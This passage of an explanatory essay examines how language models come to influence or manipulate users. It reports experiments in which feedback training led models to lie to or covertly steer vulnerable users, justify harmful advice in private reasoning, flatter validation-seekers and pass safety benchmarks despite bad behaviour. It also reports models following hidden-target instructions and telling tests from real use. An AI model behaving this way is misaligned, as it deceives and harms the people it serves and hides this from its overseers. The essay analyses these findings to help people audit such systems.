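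To prevent the behaviour, Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the model began talking people out of travelling instead, which is harder to spot. They also mixed in ordinary safety training, which did little to improve the therapy conversations even when it made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's results on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was.

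Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out private reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They acknowledge that such reasoning may not reflect what actually produces the answer. Even so, the result is a good reason to distrust any system that defends covert help as being for the person's benefit, because a system trained on approval can produce that defence for almost anything.

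This experiment is two years old, and its feedback came from another language model rather than real users. The researchers also admit that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because only a small minority of real users would have to reward bad advice. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise language models for people's well-being, offers some evidence from products in use by pointing to OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates. Flattering everyone is very different from singling out vulnerable people, but both can result from rewarding a model for pleasing people.

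*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment on what happens when a model can't tell which users are susceptible. The model learned from the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these validation-seekers from none to half. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other forum members had already judged half of the posters to be at fault.

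Before training, the model told about 34% of the at-fault posters that they had done nothing wrong. Training without validation-seekers left that figure almost unchanged, but it rose by three or four points for every ten percentage points of validation-seekers in the mix. The model still distinguished at-fault posters from others as well as before, as measured by d′, but it told both groups "you did nothing wrong" more often.

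Some versions of the posts ended with a request to be told directly if the writer was in the wrong. After training, the model still cleared at-fault posters who made this request 11 points more often than before, compared with 13 points for those who made no request. When the researchers instead showed the model each user's goal during training, it behaved much more like the model in the 2024 experiment. It cleared validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault posters who had other goals.

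A user probably couldn't notice the lowered bar, because she sees only one reply and doesn't know that the same model would have criticised her before its training. Standard tests missed the change too. One of them was measuring kindness, because it counted a warm reply as validating even when the reply also named the poster's fault.

Zhang and colleagues trained mainly one small model, using only simulated users. They also checked models that other groups had released after similar training. Compared with the models they were based on, five of the six usable ones more often cleared posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. But these models also differed in other ways. The researchers had predicted the effect in advance for two of them, and only one of those clearly showed it.

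This is still the clearest example of misalignment here, because nobody has to choose between the user's wishes and the operator's. The user asked to hear the truth, a developer training a model for empathy has no obvious reason to want it to withhold the truth, and only the score favoured the change.

### Testing models that have orders

CogManip, a newer test that Yue and colleagues gave to 13 models, mostly measures influence that the models were told to exert, so it is weaker evidence of the same thing than it looks. In the standard instructions, the researchers gave each model a "hidden KPI" (a target it had to reach), described the user's weaknesses, and told the model never to mention the target. They also asked it to write down how it planned to reach the target. A model that then schemed in its private reasoning was following those instructions.

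The differences between models are still informative. Four of them (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) averaged more than 30 points out of 150 for manipulation, clearly above the other nine. These four are also among the most capable of the 13, but GPT-5.4 is about as capable and scored lower, so greater capability doesn't necessarily lead to more manipulation. The models tended to use subtle methods, such as flattery and pretending to be neutral, and none flatly denied a fact that the user had stated.

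Yue and colleagues also changed the instructions for two of the models. DeepSeek-V3.2 did much less to make the user dependent on it when told to respect the user's independence, and somewhat more when told to push for a particular outcome. Neither instruction made much difference to how well the user resisted GPT-5.4. An auditor should therefore ask to see a company's hidden instructions, since they matter a great deal for some models.

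The scores should be interpreted cautiously. The scoring model was instructed not to give a zero lightly and to count even one superfluous expression of sympathy, which must have raised the totals. Its scores correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.46). The simulated user also followed a script that gave it a 30% to 60% chance of wavering whenever the assistant touched on a weakness. The benchmark is most useful for comparing how readily models follow instructions to manipulate.

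Laboratory tests of manipulation, like other safety tests, can also miss bad behaviour if the model recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model could therefore pass a test and might still mislead customers. Tests for learned influence also have to resemble the conversations in which the model learned it. Williams and colleagues concluded that general benchmarks probably missed their model's behaviour because they didn't include the cues that triggered it.

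### Would she endorse it if she knew?

A natural way to separate acceptable influence from misalignment is to tell the person everything about the influence and ask whether she minds. The user whose menu hid the salty dishes might say she was glad. Some readers steered by a bookshop chatbot did mind. About one in seven of those who had kept their book gave it up after the debriefing.

The test can't be applied to menu 14, because nobody could tell her how the menu works. The more serious objection is that influence can shape the endorsement, as it did with Gretchen and her salads. After two evenings of soup, the diner would be glad that the app had introduced her to it. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant finds that it gets better ratings by soothing her worries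 about her health. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and approves of how she got there, though she would have been horrified at the time she made the request.

One could go by Alice's original wishes instead, but original wishes can be poor guides too. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when he first used the recommender, serving his original wishes means keeping him one, even if he later has doubts. Carroll and colleagues also borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even though he was miserable.

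Carroll and colleagues propose allowing influence only if the person, in every state of mind they could be in, would rate the outcome at least as highly as if the system had done nothing. Suppose the diner would have eaten salad both nights without the app. The soup plan then fails, because by her original tastes it scores 8 and the two salads score 12. The rule is safe, but it can forbid almost everything, because some version of a person may always prefer to have been left alone. It could rule out even the kind of influence people seek from tutors and therapists, whom they use in order to change. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals for a system, including this one, and found that each either permitted some bad influence or was too cautious to be practical.

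A company could avoid part of this difficulty by asking people whose tastes menu 14 hasn't shaped. It could keep a comparison group on an alphabetical list, describe the menu's known effects to them, and ask whether they would want it. Advertising and habit will still have shaped their tastes.

### Does the influence serve the score?

A different test depends on why the system influences people, not on what they would say about it. Any recommender changes its users a little as a side effect, but it is suspicious if it changes them *because* doing so raises its score. Incentive was one of the four dimensions of manipulation that Carroll and others proposed in 2023.

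An investigator can check this by removing the reward and seeing whether the behaviour stops. Zhang and colleagues trained a model without validation-seekers, and the model stayed as strict as before. Krueger and colleagues moved their learners between copies of the game, so that each learner's investment benefited the next one. The investing almost stopped in the small games, but moving the learners didn't work well in the news simulation. The noodle company could retrain its software on a score that ignored repeat visits, and see whether the software still favoured menus that give people a taste for salt.

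The test suits software because nobody has to decide whether a program has intentions. But it detects incentives to influence people, and many of those are good. A collision alarm, for example, is designed to change what drivers do.

The test can also miss harm. In the 2022 simulation, even the short-sighted recommender pushed users' tastes towards one spot, though less than the far-sighted one did. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system with no incentive to change people isn't necessarily trying to keep them as they are. A user whose tastes narrow loses as much when this is a side effect as when the system does it for gain.

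### Compared with what?

Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, a system influences someone's preferences if those preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. The system has an incentive to influence them if every highest-scoring policy would do so. An investigator could then treat a large departure from the no-action baseline as a warning.

One objection is that no neutral baseline exists. A food-ordering app that does nothing shows no menu. The 2022 simulation used random recommendations as a substitute, but a random menu still puts some dish at the top. The choice of baseline can also reverse the direction of the measured influence. With Menu 14, 11.5% of users buy soup. Suppose 9% would buy it from an alphabetical list, where it appears near the bottom, and 12% would buy it from a list ordered by popularity. Menu 14 then pushes people towards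 soup by 2.5 percentage points compared with the alphabetical list, but away from it by half a point compared with the popularity list.

A baseline isn't necessarily good either. If someone is developing a habit of midnight eating that would continue without the app, this test would flag an app that helped her stop. Carroll and colleagues accept that a system held to the baseline can't improve on it.

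These objections show that no single baseline is correct, but comparing a system against several can still be useful. If the system moves people in the same direction relative to all of them, and that direction profits the company, the company should explain why. If the direction depends on the baseline, as it does here, the influence is probably too small or too ambiguous to prove much by itself.

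The table applies the three tests to the three kinds of influence.

| | Would she endorse it after disclosure? | Does the influence serve the score or the order? | Does it depart from a baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered influence | Often not | Yes | Yes, if it works |
| Learned influence | Perhaps, but it may have changed what she endorses | Yes | Yes, though how far depends on the baseline |
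| Covert help | Yes, by assumption | Yes, if the score tracks her goal | Yes, if it works |

Only endorsement separates covert help from the other cases, but it is also the test that influence can most easily corrupt. The other two tests work better as warnings. They can show that a system has a reason to change people and is changing them, but someone still has to ask whether those people wanted the change.

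### What developers tell their models

The companies that build language models publish rules for how the models should behave, which provide another standard for judging the models. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced a 2025 version of its rules, says that models should help users make their own decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". It also sets out a chain of command, in which OpenAI's instructions come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Users and developers can override most of the guidelines, within limits that OpenAI sets.

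That order of priority matters most when someone has instructed the AI to influence people. The noodle company would be a developer in this sense, and a default that it can switch off protects its customers only while the company leaves it on. Rules that developers can't switch off have to cover the other cases. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists one against facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views, which would seem to forbid the covert campaign about basic income but not a campaign about soup. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a public framework that people outside the company can understand and help to shape.

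Anthropic wrote *Claude's constitution* mainly for its model, Claude, to read, and uses human terms such as virtue and wisdom to describe the conduct it hopes for. Anthropic acknowledges in the document that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to what it describes. It promises to report the gaps it finds, for instance in the system cards for its models.

That concession is relevant to learned influence, which no written rule can prevent. The model in the 2024 experiment had already been through safety training, and a few rounds of rewarding it for users' thumbs-up undid much of that training. Still, if a model breaks a published rule because doing so raised a score, it is misaligned with its developer, even if the company running the app is pleased with the sales and the customer liked the soup.
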